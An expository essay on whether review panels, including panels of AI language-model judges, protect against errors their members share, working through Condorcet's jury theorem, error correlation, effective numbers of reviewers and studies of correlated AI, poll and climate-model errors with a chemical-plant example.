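# Whether group review protects against errors its reviewers share

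## How a review panel works and what a shared flaw does to it

The members of a review panel each judge a proposal, and their combined verdict decides whether it takes effect. Juries work more or less this way, as do ethics committees and the boards that approve changes to an aircraft. Researchers have also begun to build panels of AI models that vote on the quality of another model's output. Panels have several reviewers because one may notice what another has overlooked. This helps less when the reviewers overlook the same things, as they quite often do.

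Suppose a company that runs chemical plants puts every proposed change to its equipment before a panel of five. Each reviewer, whether a person or an AI model, reads the proposal and either approves it or objects. Some proposals are sound and others would eventually cause an accident, but nobody knows at the time which is which. The panel can make two kinds of error. A miss is approving a proposal that the panel should have stopped, and a false block is rejecting one that should have gone ahead. The two are seldom equally harmful. Here, a miss could lead to an explosion, while a false block means forgoing an improvement, so a single figure for how often the panel is right can mislead. Courts have the same difficulty with false convictions and false acquittals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a survey of the mathematics of group decisions, describes a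 way of scoring verdicts that weights the two errors differently.

The company must also decide how to combine the five opinions into one verdict. Under a majority check, a proposal passes if more than half of the reviewers approve, so three approvals are enough. Under a veto, one objection stops a proposal, so all five reviewers must approve. A dangerous proposal therefore passes the majority check if at least three reviewers miss the danger, but passes the veto only if all five miss it. However, the veto also lets one mistaken objection block a sound proposal.

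### What five independent reviewers achieve

The classical argument for numbers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. His concern at the outset, as Block recounts in *Truth and Probability* (1998), was that juries might condemn the innocent, and he looked for the way of voting that made a true verdict most probable. Condorcet's jury theorem, in its modern form, is about an odd number of voters who choose by majority between two options, one of which is correct. It has two premises:

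- Competence: each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and *p* is greater than 1/2.
- Independence: whether one voter chooses correctly makes no difference to the probability that the others do.

If both hold, the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows, and it approaches certainty as the group grows without limit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens such voters to repeated tosses of one coin that is biased towards the truth. In three tosses, the wrong side may well come up twice. In a thousand tosses of a coin that lands on the truth 60% of the time, the share of correct tosses will be close to 60%, well above the half needed for a correct majority. Adding two reviewers to a panel of three can change the outcome only if the three were split two to one. In that case, the newcomers correct a wrong verdict if both are right, and overturn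 a correct one if both are wrong. For independent voters, the ratio of corrected to overturned verdicts is *p* to 1 − *p*, whatever the size of the panel, so each added pair of competent voters makes the majority more likely to be right.

Now put figures to the chemical company's panel. Suppose that each reviewer misses 14.5% of bad proposals, so that *p* is 0.855 where bad proposals are concerned, and that the misses are independent. The majority check lets a bad proposal through if three, four or all five reviewers miss it, which has the probability

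10 × 0.145³ × 0.855² + 5 × 0.145⁴ × 0.855 + 0.145⁵ ≈ 0.024

where the factors 10 and 5 count the ways of picking the three or four reviewers who err. The panel thus misses 2.4% of bad proposals, about a sixth of what one reviewer misses. With three reviewers the figure would be 5.7%, and with nine 0.5%. The veto fails only if all five miss, and the probability of that is 0.145⁵, or 0.006%. Out of 100,000 bad proposals a lone reviewer would approve 14,500, the majority check about 2,400 and the veto about six. These figures serve as a benchmark: they are the protection that a panel of this size would give if nothing tied its members' mistakes together.

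The theorem needs both premises. Condorcet saw that the result reverses when voters are more often wrong than right, since each added voter then makes a wrong verdict more likely. Block reports that Condorcet therefore favoured a smaller assembly for societies with unequal education, which he took to be most societies. Five independent reviewers who each miss 80% of some difficult class of proposals will miss 94% of it by majority vote. A reviewer with a good overall record may still be wrong about most proposals in such a class, provided the class is small.

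### Individual and shared error

Independence is the harder premise to satisfy, and the effect of losing it is easiest to see when reviewers give numbers instead of votes. At a cattle fair in 1906, the statistician Francis Galton came upon a competition to guess the slaughter weight of an ox. The median guess was within 0.8% of the true weight, far better than the individual guesses. Some people had guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely offset one another.

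One can write any reviewer's estimate as a sum:

estimate = true value + shared error + individual error

Individual error varies from reviewer to reviewer and averages out to zero over many of them. Shared error is the same for every reviewer, so averaging does not reduce it. If the individual errors are independent, averaging *n* estimates divides their typical size by the square root of *n*, so five reviewers reduce it to about 45% of its original size and a hundred reduce it to 10%.

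Suppose five engineers estimate how many years a pipe will last, and the true answer is ten. All five rely on a manufacturer's table that overstates the pipe's life by four years, and their individual errors are +2, −1, +1, −3 and +1. Their answers are then 16, 13, 15, 11 and 15 years, which average 14. Averaging cancels the individual errors but leaves the four-year error from the table. Someone who saw only the five answers would see ordinary disagreement around 14 and no sign that the true answer was lower than all of them. A counterpart of Condorcet's theorem applies to averaged estimates, but it requires each estimate to be correct in expectation, which rules out a shared error like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that condition both essential and suspicious.

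The same division applies to votes, although they do not add up as estimates do. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe a trial in which the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime. The jurors may all reason well and still all convict. In their model, the evidence is an imperfect sign of the truth, and each juror's vote is an imperfect reading of the evidence. Majority voting reduces the error in the readings but not the error in the evidence. They illustrate the resulting dependence between votes with an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and has watched ten jurors vote to acquit. The observer will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. Under Condorcet's premise, the ten votes would have been no guide to the eleventh.

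In the extreme case, the five reviewers at the chemical company always err on the same proposals. Each still misses 14.5% of the bad ones, but the majority check and the veto now miss 14.5% too, because all five reviewers vote the same way. No one could detect this from a single reviewer's record, since members of the benchmark panel and the identical panel have the same miss rate. Detecting it requires comparing two reviewers' records. Two independent reviewers would both miss 2.1% of bad proposals (0.145 squared), whereas two identical ones would both miss 14.5%.

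### Why reviewers who never confer still err together

Votes cast in secret by people who have never met can still be correlated, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain in *Independent Opinions?*. Opinions are causally independent if none of them influences another, and probabilistically independent if learning one gives no information about the rest. A secret ballot ensures only causal independence, because something else may affect all the voters at once. In their example, jurors see more good in a defendant when the sun is shining. One juror's vote to acquit is then evidence that the day is sunny, which makes it more probable that the next juror acquits, though neither knows what the other thinks. The general principle, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is that if two things do not affect each other, any correlation between them comes from their common causes and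 disappears once those causes are held fixed.

A common cause is not always harmful. If all five reviewers read the same accurate inspection report, they will tend to be right together. The difficulty of a case is also a common cause, since a well-hidden danger is harder for everyone to find. Common causes link the reviewers' successes and failures. If one reviewer errs, it is more likely that something misleading is at work and that the others have erred too. A common cause creates a shared flaw when it makes the reviewers err on the same cases, and the cases on which every reviewer fails are the panel's blind spot. Five kinds of cause matter most for a review panel.

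Shared evidence is the most familiar source of shared error. If the inspector misreads a gauge, all five reviewers start from the same error because they work from the inspector's report. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a team of doctors who must judge whether a woman is pregnant after a test has given a rare false negative. A larger team would have the same test result. Jurors share evidence by design, because rules of evidence confine them to what they have all heard in the courtroom.

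Shared training or a shared method has the same effect less directly. If the five engineers learned from one textbook to disregard vibration, they will all disregard it, even if each inspects a different part of the plant. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in AI models by having nine language models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Individually, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,000 items, but they were all wrong on 51. About half of the errors on these items were wrong answers of "contradiction", although that was the right label for only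 about a sixth of the whole set, which strongly suggests that the models share a habit. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which the annotators disagreed most, so some of the 51 may have no clear answer, but ambiguity alone seems unlikely to push nine models towards the same label. The experiment also does not establish that training is the cause, and the models are older than those now in use.

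Reviewers may also influence one another. For example, the chief engineer may speak first and the other four fall into line. The votes are then not even causally independent, because the leader's opinion is a common cause of the rest. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that if most members blindly follow the leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. The same can happen without a leader when people vote in turn and each trusts the earlier votes more than their own reading. Talk among reviewers can also spread good information, and whether it helps on balance is a separate question.

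The wording of a question affects everyone who answers it. If the company's form asks whether a change complies with the safety code, five reviewers may truthfully answer yes about a change that complies but is dangerous. How the options are divided can have a subtler effect. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, discusses an objection by the philosopher David Estlund. A town may choose between a road bridge and a footbridge, or between one exactly specified road bridge (two lanes, plants, no street lights) and every other bridge it could build. Such a specific option seems unlikely to be the right answer, so each voter may be more likely than not to reject it even when it is right. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this happens only when one option is much more specific than the other. That is a fair defence of jury theorems in general, but it does little to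 help a panel whose form puts the question that way.

Finally, reviewers may be chosen because they think alike. The plant manager appoints five reviewers whom the manager has found sensible in the past, which in practice means that they tend to agree with the manager. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace addressed this worry in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), where he considered whether an assembly should replace its members all at once or a few at a time. He recommended replacing a few at a time, because elections follow the opinion that dominates when they take place, and staggering them would let the opinions of different years temper one another.

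### What is left of the protection

Laplace also saw that a common cause can make a unanimous verdict less reliable. He compared a court of 212 judges that condemns by 112 votes to 100 with a jury of twelve that condemns unanimously. The margin is twelve votes in both. On his assumptions, the probability of error is nearly one fifth for the court and 1 in 8,192 for the jury, because unanimity indicates that the proof was strong. But in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* he added the condition that passions and ordinary prejudices "do not affect at the same time all the judges". Where they do, the judges may agree because of the prejudice and not the proof. The effect can be large. When the nine language models were unanimous, they were right on 290 of 319 items, or 90.9%, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time.

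Even when a panel's members are individually competent, vote in secret and agree completely, their verdict may be worth little more than one reviewer's. It may also be worth much more, since a weak common cause leaves much of the benefit of having several reviewers. Theorems for dependent voters give the remaining benefit, and the loss can be expressed as an effective number of reviewers, meaning the number of independent reviewers whose average would vary as much as the panel's does. The five reviewers at the chemical company each miss 14.5% of bad proposals. If their errors were independent, the panel would miss 2.4% under majority rule and 0.006% if any one reviewer could veto a proposal, while complete dependence would leave the miss rate at 14.5% under both rules. The remaining questions are how much of that protection survives a shared flaw under each voting rule, and how one could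 tell.

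## Measuring how many independent opinions a panel holds

To find out how often its reviewers are wrong on the same cases, the chemical company needs cases with known answers, such as old proposals whose consequences have since become clear. All five reviewers judge every case without seeing one another's verdicts. The company records a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct verdict, then compares the records of each pair of reviewers.

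### From error records to an effective number

Suppose the test set contains 1,000 bad proposals. Each reviewer misses 145 of them, and in an average pair both reviewers miss the same 71. Independent reviewers would both miss only about 21. For two reviewers with the same miss rate *q*, the error correlation is

r = (share that both miss − q²) / (q(1 − q)) = (0.071 − 0.021) / (0.145 × 0.855) ≈ 0.40

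The numerator is the excess of joint misses over what chance would produce. The denominator is the largest value this excess can take, which it reaches when the two reviewers err on exactly the same cases. Five reviewers form ten pairs, and the mean of the ten correlations is the panel's *r*. The effective number of reviewers is then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which for this panel is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.40), or 1.9.

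If each reviewer's errors have variance *s*², the average of *n* reviewers' independent errors has variance *s*²/*n*. A correlation of *r* between reviewers' errors adds a term for every pair, so the variance of the average becomes *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Dividing *s*² by this variance gives the formula for the effective number, which equals *n* when *r* is 0 and 1 when *r* is 1.

For any positive *r*, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.40 the limit is 2.5, so ten reviewers count as 2.2 and fifty as 2.4, provided that the correlation stays the same as the panel grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* for a decision maker who consults several sources with correlated errors, and found the upper bounds "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts'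 Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same limit for experts who report probabilities.

The effective number describes averages. Panels with the same mean correlation can differ widely in how often all their members fail at once, so the effective number cannot predict how well a veto works.

The company should calculate *r* separately for misses and for false blocks. If nine proposals in ten are sound, a pooled figure will mostly reflect how the reviewers treat sound proposals, but the company cares more about explosions. The company also needs many bad proposals to get a reliable estimate. With only 100, a pair of reviewers would be expected to miss seven of the same ones, but luck could easily make it five or ten. If each reviewer's own miss rate stayed the same, five joint misses would give a correlation of 0.23 and ten would give 0.64. Applied to the whole panel, those correlations would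 give effective numbers of 2.6 and 1.4.

### What a larger panel cannot average away

When reviewers give numbers instead of votes, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Here *b* is the shared bias, the amount by which the reviewers err in the same direction on every case. Their individual errors have variance *s*² around that bias, and *r* is the correlation between two reviewers' individual errors. Adding reviewers shrinks only the last term, (1 − *r*)/*n*. It does not reduce the bias or *s*²*r*, the part of the individual errors that the reviewers share on a given case.

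Suppose the manufacturer's table that the five engineers use to estimate the lives of pipes overstates every life by four years, so that *b* is 4. The engineers' individual errors have a typical size of two years, so *s*² is 4, and a correlation of 0.25. The squared error is 20 for one engineer and 17.6 for the average of five, and it approaches 17 as more engineers are added. These correspond to typical errors of 4.5, 4.2 and 4.1 years. Correcting the table would reduce the five engineers' typical error to about 1.3 years.

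Correlation is not affected by an error that is the same on every case, because it measures only whether errors rise and fall together from case to case. If the engineers' errors were otherwise independent, *r* would be zero and the effective number would be five, even though their average would still be four years too high. Anyone testing a panel of estimators therefore needs to measure the mean error as well as the correlation.

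Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested the error formula on language models. They gave ten models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity, and averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of the same model. The mean error, measured in powers of ten, was 1.84 for a single copy, 1.73 for five copies and 1.71 for thirty. On average, 87% of the squared error was common to all copies of a model, so averaging could not remove it. The formula predicted the error at each panel size to within 0.6% on average. Combining five models from different developers reduced the error more, to 1.45, compared with 1.95 for the panel's average member and 1.80 for its best. The models were small and the problems were all of one kind, so these percentages may not apply to other panels.

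### Nine AI judges

Kohli applied the effective-number formula to the nine language models that labelled sentence pairs. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, and the correlations between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. Nine judges with that mean correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Kohli repeated the test with 1,000 items from each of three other datasets. In one, the judges did the same task with different sentences. In another, they chose which of two hypotheses better fitted a situation, and in the third, RewardBench, they chose the better of two answers to a prompt. The table gives the results, along with simulated results for judges who had the same individual error patterns but voted independently.

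| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Two answers (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

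Most of the benefit came from the first few judges. On the first dataset, panels of five had an average effective number of 1.96, and the other four judges together added 0.22. Dropping a judge made the panel slightly more accurate in six of nine cases. Rewording the question or reordering the labels barely changed the effective number, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

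Combining the votes in more sophisticated ways recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting judges by their measured accuracy, and also the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes without an answer key. At best, these closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, and on the first dataset the Dawid–Skene method did worse than a plain majority vote. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

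Kohli concludes that the problem is the votes, not how they are combined. That is probably right for methods that only weight votes. However, the majority was wrong on 280 of the first 1,000 items, and all nine judges were wrong on only 51 of them, so at least one judge had the right label on the other 229. Someone who read the judges' reasons might have corrected some of those errors.

The comparison with the best judge also needs care, because Kohli could identify that judge only after scoring all nine. It was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the first dataset and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second and on RewardBench. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the first dataset, so using the panel instead of a judge picked at random would have gained 4.5 percentage points on average. Someone with an answer key could test the judges first and pick the most accurate, but that judge might not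 be the most accurate on new cases.

A more serious objection is that many of the items had no clear answer, though this cannot be the main explanation for the correlation. On 22 of the 51 items that every model got wrong, no label received half of the human annotators' votes, which determined the answer key. If the models all settle on a defensible minority reading of such an item, the scoring counts it as a shared error and the correlation goes up. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent judges. The lowest figure among the four datasets also comes from RewardBench, where the answers do not depend on annotator votes.

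### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

When a question has several wrong answers, two reviewers can both be wrong and still disagree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used published answers from 71 models on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions and from 349 models on another set of 12,032. On the first set, models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

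Agreement on the same wrong answer matters when a panel chooses among many options. The right answer can win with well under half of the votes if the wrong votes scatter, but it can lose if they gather on one option. The measure is of no use for a panel that only approves or objects, because two reviewers who both miss a danger have necessarily both approved. Comparing agreement with random choice can also overstate how much reviewers have in common, because some wrong options result from an easy slip that solvers with nothing else in common would still make.

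Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. They suggest that newer models may be converging. Another possibility is that accurate models are marked wrong mainly on the hardest questions and on those with a mistaken answer key. Where the key is mistaken, the best models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues' results do not separate these explanations, but under either one we should not expect stronger models' errors to be more independent.

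### Forecasts, polls and climate models

The highest correlation comes from a forecasting study. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was no lower after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro puts the effective number at about 1.3, which is the limit 1/*r* as the panel grows. For three models, the formula gives 1.18.

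Errors defined in this way would be correlated even if the forecasters were perfect, because each forecaster's error depends on the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know that an event has a 70% chance, and both say so. If it happens, both have an error of −0.3, and if it does not, both have an error of +0.7. Their errors are identical on every question, although neither has made a mistake.

Comparing the models with human forecasters allows a rough correction for luck. The models' mean squared errors were between 0.161 and 0.183, while the combined forecast of humans on Metaculus had an error of 0.084 on the same questions. Luck can hardly account for more than that 0.084. Subtracting it from both the models' shared error and their total error leaves a correlation of about 0.5, or about 1.5 effective forecasters out of three, so the models still share much of their error. The calculation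 assumes that the models' avoidable errors were unrelated to luck, and it treats any information that the crowd had and the models lacked as a shared flaw.

The published figures vary so much that it is hard to say whether people do better. Spiro cites earlier research that found human forecasters' errors typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' best estimates with values that later became known and also found only modest dependence. But Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

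Part of the spread may come from what researchers chose to correlate. In one of Broomell and Budescu's examples, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, and their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60. They presumably agreed partly because they could all tell a good year from a bad one. A correlation between answers partly reflects knowledge the experts share, so putting it into the effective-number formula would understate what the panel is worth.

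Elections provide better evidence on shared error, since many polls estimate the same result. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections from 1998 to 2014. They used a statistical model to separate the error common to all polls of an election from the scatter between polls. The average size of the common error, ignoring its direction, was 2.1 percentage points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. Averaging more polls does not reduce this error. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that it arises because pollsters fail to reach the same groups of people and make similar assumptions about who will vote.

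Across all the elections the errors favoured neither party, so the polls had almost no constant bias. Their common error changed from one election to the next, so it belongs to *s*²*r* in the formula for averages rather than to *b*². The typical total error of a Senate poll was 3.7 points. The common errors averaged 2.1 points in size, and if they follow a bell curve, they make up about half of the squared error. The correlation between two polls is then about 0.5, so any number of Senate polls is worth at most about two independent ones.

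The total error was about twice what pollsters' reported margins imply, since those margins usually cover only the chance involved in drawing a sample. Doubling every margin would be a mistake, however. As a reader pointed out in the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the study, a larger sample narrows the reported margin without reducing the error that polls share. Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the study, agreed. Another comment there describes newer work on 6,375 Senate polls from 1990 to 2022, which found that errors were becoming smaller but more uniform. If so, polls have become more accurate, but averaging them helps less than it used to.

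Climate scientists also average over many models, and Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models they really have. They compared 24 models' simulations of the late twentieth century with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature, and measured how similar the models' error maps were. The 24 models were equivalent to only three or four independent ones. When the error pattern common to all the models was removed, the number rose to between 7.5 and 9. The lower figure is the relevant one for judging how far the average may be from the truth, because averaging does not remove the common pattern. The higher figure is relevant to how much the models differ apart from that pattern. Several research centres had contributed more than one model, but leaving out six such near-duplicates made little difference.

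These figures are not directly comparable with the 2.18 for AI judges. Pennell and Reichler obtained the count of three or four with a different formula, which for equally correlated models simplifies to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*²). Because this formula squares the correlation, it gives a larger number than the formula for averages. With 24 models and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 3.6 and the formula for averages gives 1.9. A reported number of effective members is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

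### Difficult cases and faulty answer keys

Reviewers' errors would still be somewhat correlated even if the reviewers had no flaw in common. Suppose that half of the chemical company's bad proposals are plainly dangerous and each reviewer misses 1% of them, while the danger in the other half is well hidden and each reviewer misses 28%. The overall miss rate is still 14.5%. The reviewers err independently on any given proposal, but two of them will both miss 3.9% of all bad proposals instead of 2.1%, because most of their misses are in the harder half. That gives a correlation of 0.15, and the five reviewers count as 3.1 independent ones. In general, as Fortuna and Bertalanič note, the correlation between such reviewers equals the variance of the miss rate across cases, divided by *q*(1 − *q*).

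This panel does miss more than the benchmark panel would, but the company cannot fix that by replacing reviewers with others of the same ability who find the same cases hard. It would do better to make hidden dangers easier to see, for instance by asking for more inspection data. A high correlation shows that reviewers fail together, but choosing a remedy also requires knowing why.

In one test, Kohli tried to separate the two causes by shuffling each model's errors among items on which human annotators had disagreed to a similar degree. This kept the rough difficulty of the items but broke any other link between the models, and the mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what a language model finds hard, so difficulty may explain more of the correlation than the remaining 0.060, but it would have to explain much more to account for all of it.

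Kohli also built a human comparison by drawing ten labels at random for each item from those of the 100 annotators. Such draws are independent once the item is fixed, so only differences between items can make them correlated. The ten draws were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions, depending on the dataset, which would be 3.9 to 5.5 for a panel of nine. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 on the same datasets. The comparison favors the humans because the correct label was defined as the one most annotators chose, so the annotators as a group could never be wrong.

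Errors in the answer key can distort the correlation in either direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the reference answers to 144 of their 529 estimation problems were more than a thousand times larger or smaller than the median estimate of their ten models. Some were absurd, such as an astronomical number of ancestors for one person. A wrong reference answer makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Removing the 144 problems lowered the correlation between different models' errors from 0.63 to 0.41. The second figure may be too low, because the filter would also remove any problem where the reference was right and most models were wildly wrong.

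The opposite distortion is more dangerous for a review panel. If the people who wrote the answer key share the reviewers' flaw, they will mark the shared error as correct. The chemical company's engineers all learned to disregard vibration, and the engineers who labeled the old proposals good or bad may have learned the same. If so, a proposal that will shake a pipe loose is labeled good in the test set, and the five approvals it receives count as five correct answers.

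## What a majority vote removes and what it leaves

A majority vote usually corrects a mistake that only a few reviewers make, but if most of them make it, the vote turns a likely error into an almost certain one. The error correlation averages over both kinds of case, so the chemical company cannot calculate its panel's miss rate from the correlation alone. It also needs to know how the misses are distributed across the proposals.

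### The one-half result

Each bad proposal has its own probability *t* that a reviewer misses the danger in it. For a valve that visibly leaks, *t* might be 0.01. For corrosion that only a metallurgist would suspect, it might be 0.8. Suppose the reviewers err independently on any given proposal. Anything they share, such as a textbook or an inspection report, then affects their votes only by raising or lowering *t*. The average of *t* over all bad proposals is the individual miss rate, here 14.5%. If *t* were the same for every bad proposal, the reviewers' errors would also be independent over all bad proposals taken together, as Condorcet assumed.

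This description fits any panel that meets two conditions. The reviewers must be interchangeable, so that the probability of a pattern of votes depends only on how many err and not on who does, and it must be possible to keep adding reviewers of the same sort. Their votes then behave exactly as if chance first picked a value of *t* for the case and each reviewer erred independently with that probability. This follows from a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which Krishna Ladha applied to juries in 1993, as Braha and de Aguiar (2026) recount in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*. A panel of one chemist, one electrician and three economists does not fit, because each speciality would need its own *t*.

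Now let the panel grow while the proposal stays the same. Among *n* reviewers, the share who err is close to *t* and typically strays from it by √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*), which shrinks towards zero. If *t* is below one half, the wrong votes end up in the minority and the panel is right. If *t* is above one half, they end up in the majority and the panel is wrong. At exactly one half the verdict remains a coin toss. Over all bad proposals, therefore,

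miss rate of a very large panel = share of cases with *t* > 1/2, plus half the share with *t* = 1/2

This is the panel's shared-error floor, the miss rate that remains no matter how many similar reviewers the company adds. The same formula gives the floor for false blocks if *t* stands for the probability that a reviewer objects to a sound proposal.

A panel approaches the floor faster the further *t* is from one half. When *t* is 0.3, a panel of five misses the danger 16% of the time by majority vote, and a panel of 25 misses it less than 2% of the time. When *t* is 0.7, going from five reviewers to 25 raises the miss rate from 84% to over 98%. In general, the probability that the majority takes the less likely side is at most e^(−2*n*(*t* − 1/2)²), a standard bound that Fortuna and Bertalanič use for panels of AI models. Improvement is slow when *t* is close to one half. At 0.45, five reviewers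 miss the danger 41% of the time, and 101 reviewers still miss it about 16% of the time.

When a panel chooses among several answers, the right one needs only more votes than any other, so voting can help even when each reviewer is right less than half the time. A very large panel then picks whichever answer a reviewer is most likely to give. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with up to 30 copies of each of 13 language models, and the prediction matched the voting accuracy to within 0.5 percentage points on average. Voting changed accuracy little, even though at least one copy often had the right answer. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time, at least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4% of the problems, and a vote among five copies was right on 34.1%. On competition problems the corresponding figures were 29.7%, 47.1% and 31.3%. The models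 had to answer before explaining themselves, which probably lowered all these accuracies, but the comparison between one copy and a vote is still fair.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also prove a limit on what voting can change. In a very large panel, voting moves the miss probability of a case from *t* to either 0 or 1, so it changes that probability by *t* or by 1 − *t*, whichever is smaller. The smaller of the two is never more than 2*t*(1 − *t*), and the average of 2*t*(1 − *t*) over all cases works out to

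2*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

where *q* is the individual miss rate and *r* the error correlation. With *q* at 14.5% and *r* at 0.9, a vote can therefore raise or lower the miss rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. With *r* at 0.31 the limit is 17 points, which is more than the whole miss rate and so tells the company nothing.

### Two panels with the same error correlation

Between those extremes, the result depends on how *t* varies from case to case. Suppose that in two versions of the company's panel, each reviewer misses 14.5% of bad proposals and the error correlation is 0.31, somewhat lower than in the earlier example. By the formula for averages, each panel counts as 2.2 independent reviewers.

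The first version has a blind spot. All the reviewers miss the same 5% of bad proposals, perhaps those that involve vibration, and each misses 10% of the rest independently. The individual miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

and two reviewers both miss a proposal with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10² = 0.0595

This gives an error correlation of (0.0595 − 0.0210) / 0.124 = 0.31. Outside the blind spot, three or more of five reviewers miss the danger with probability

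10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

so the majority check misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 = 0.058, or 5.8%, of bad proposals. As the panel grows, the second term vanishes and the miss rate tends to 5.0%.

In the second version, proposals range continuously from obvious ones to a few that would deceive nearly anyone. A convenient model is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and when *t* follows it, reviewers' errors have a correlation of 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). A Beta(0.32, 1.90) distribution gives the required mean of 14.5% and correlation of 0.31 (the first parameter is 0.322 before rounding). About half of the proposals then have a *t* below 5%, and 7.8% have a *t* above one half.

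To find the majority's miss rate, one averages the probability of three, four or five misses over all values of *t*. For *k* misses among five reviewers the average is

C(5, *k*) × [*a*(*a* + 1)…(*a* + *k* − 1)] × [*b*(*b* + 1)…(*b* + 4 − *k*)] / [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)…(*a* + *b* + 4)]

where C(5, *k*) counts the ways of picking the *k* who err, and a bracket with no factors in it equals 1. The result is 5.55% for three misses, 3.18% for four and 1.45% for five, which add up to 10.2%. The floor is the share of proposals with *t* above one half, 7.8%.

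| Number of reviewers | Independent errors | Blind spot | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 7.7% | 11.3% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| Very many | 0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |

The graded panel does worse, even though it has no proposal that reviewers are certain to miss. Voting can do no harm in the blind-spot panel, because a lone reviewer would miss every proposal in the blind spot anyway, but it does some harm in the graded panel. There, a lone reviewer catches about a third of the proposals with *t* above one half, so these contribute 5.2 percentage points to the individual miss rate of 14.5%. A very large panel misses all of them, which raises their contribution to 7.8 points, but it removes the other 9.3 points, which come from proposals that most reviewers judge correctly. The graded panel also improves more slowly with size,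 because many of its proposals have *t* close to one half.

The company could tell the two panels apart by counting how many reviewers miss each proposal in its test set. With 1,000 bad proposals, the expected counts are as follows.

| Reviewers who miss the proposal | Blind-spot panel | Graded panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 561 | 632 |
| One | 312 | 173 |
| Two | 69 | 93 |
| Three | 8 | 55 |
| Four | 0 | 32 |
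| All five | 50 | 14 |

If almost no proposals have four misses but many have five, that suggests a blind spot. The company could then check what those 50 proposals have in common. The graded panel's failures are likely to be more mixed.

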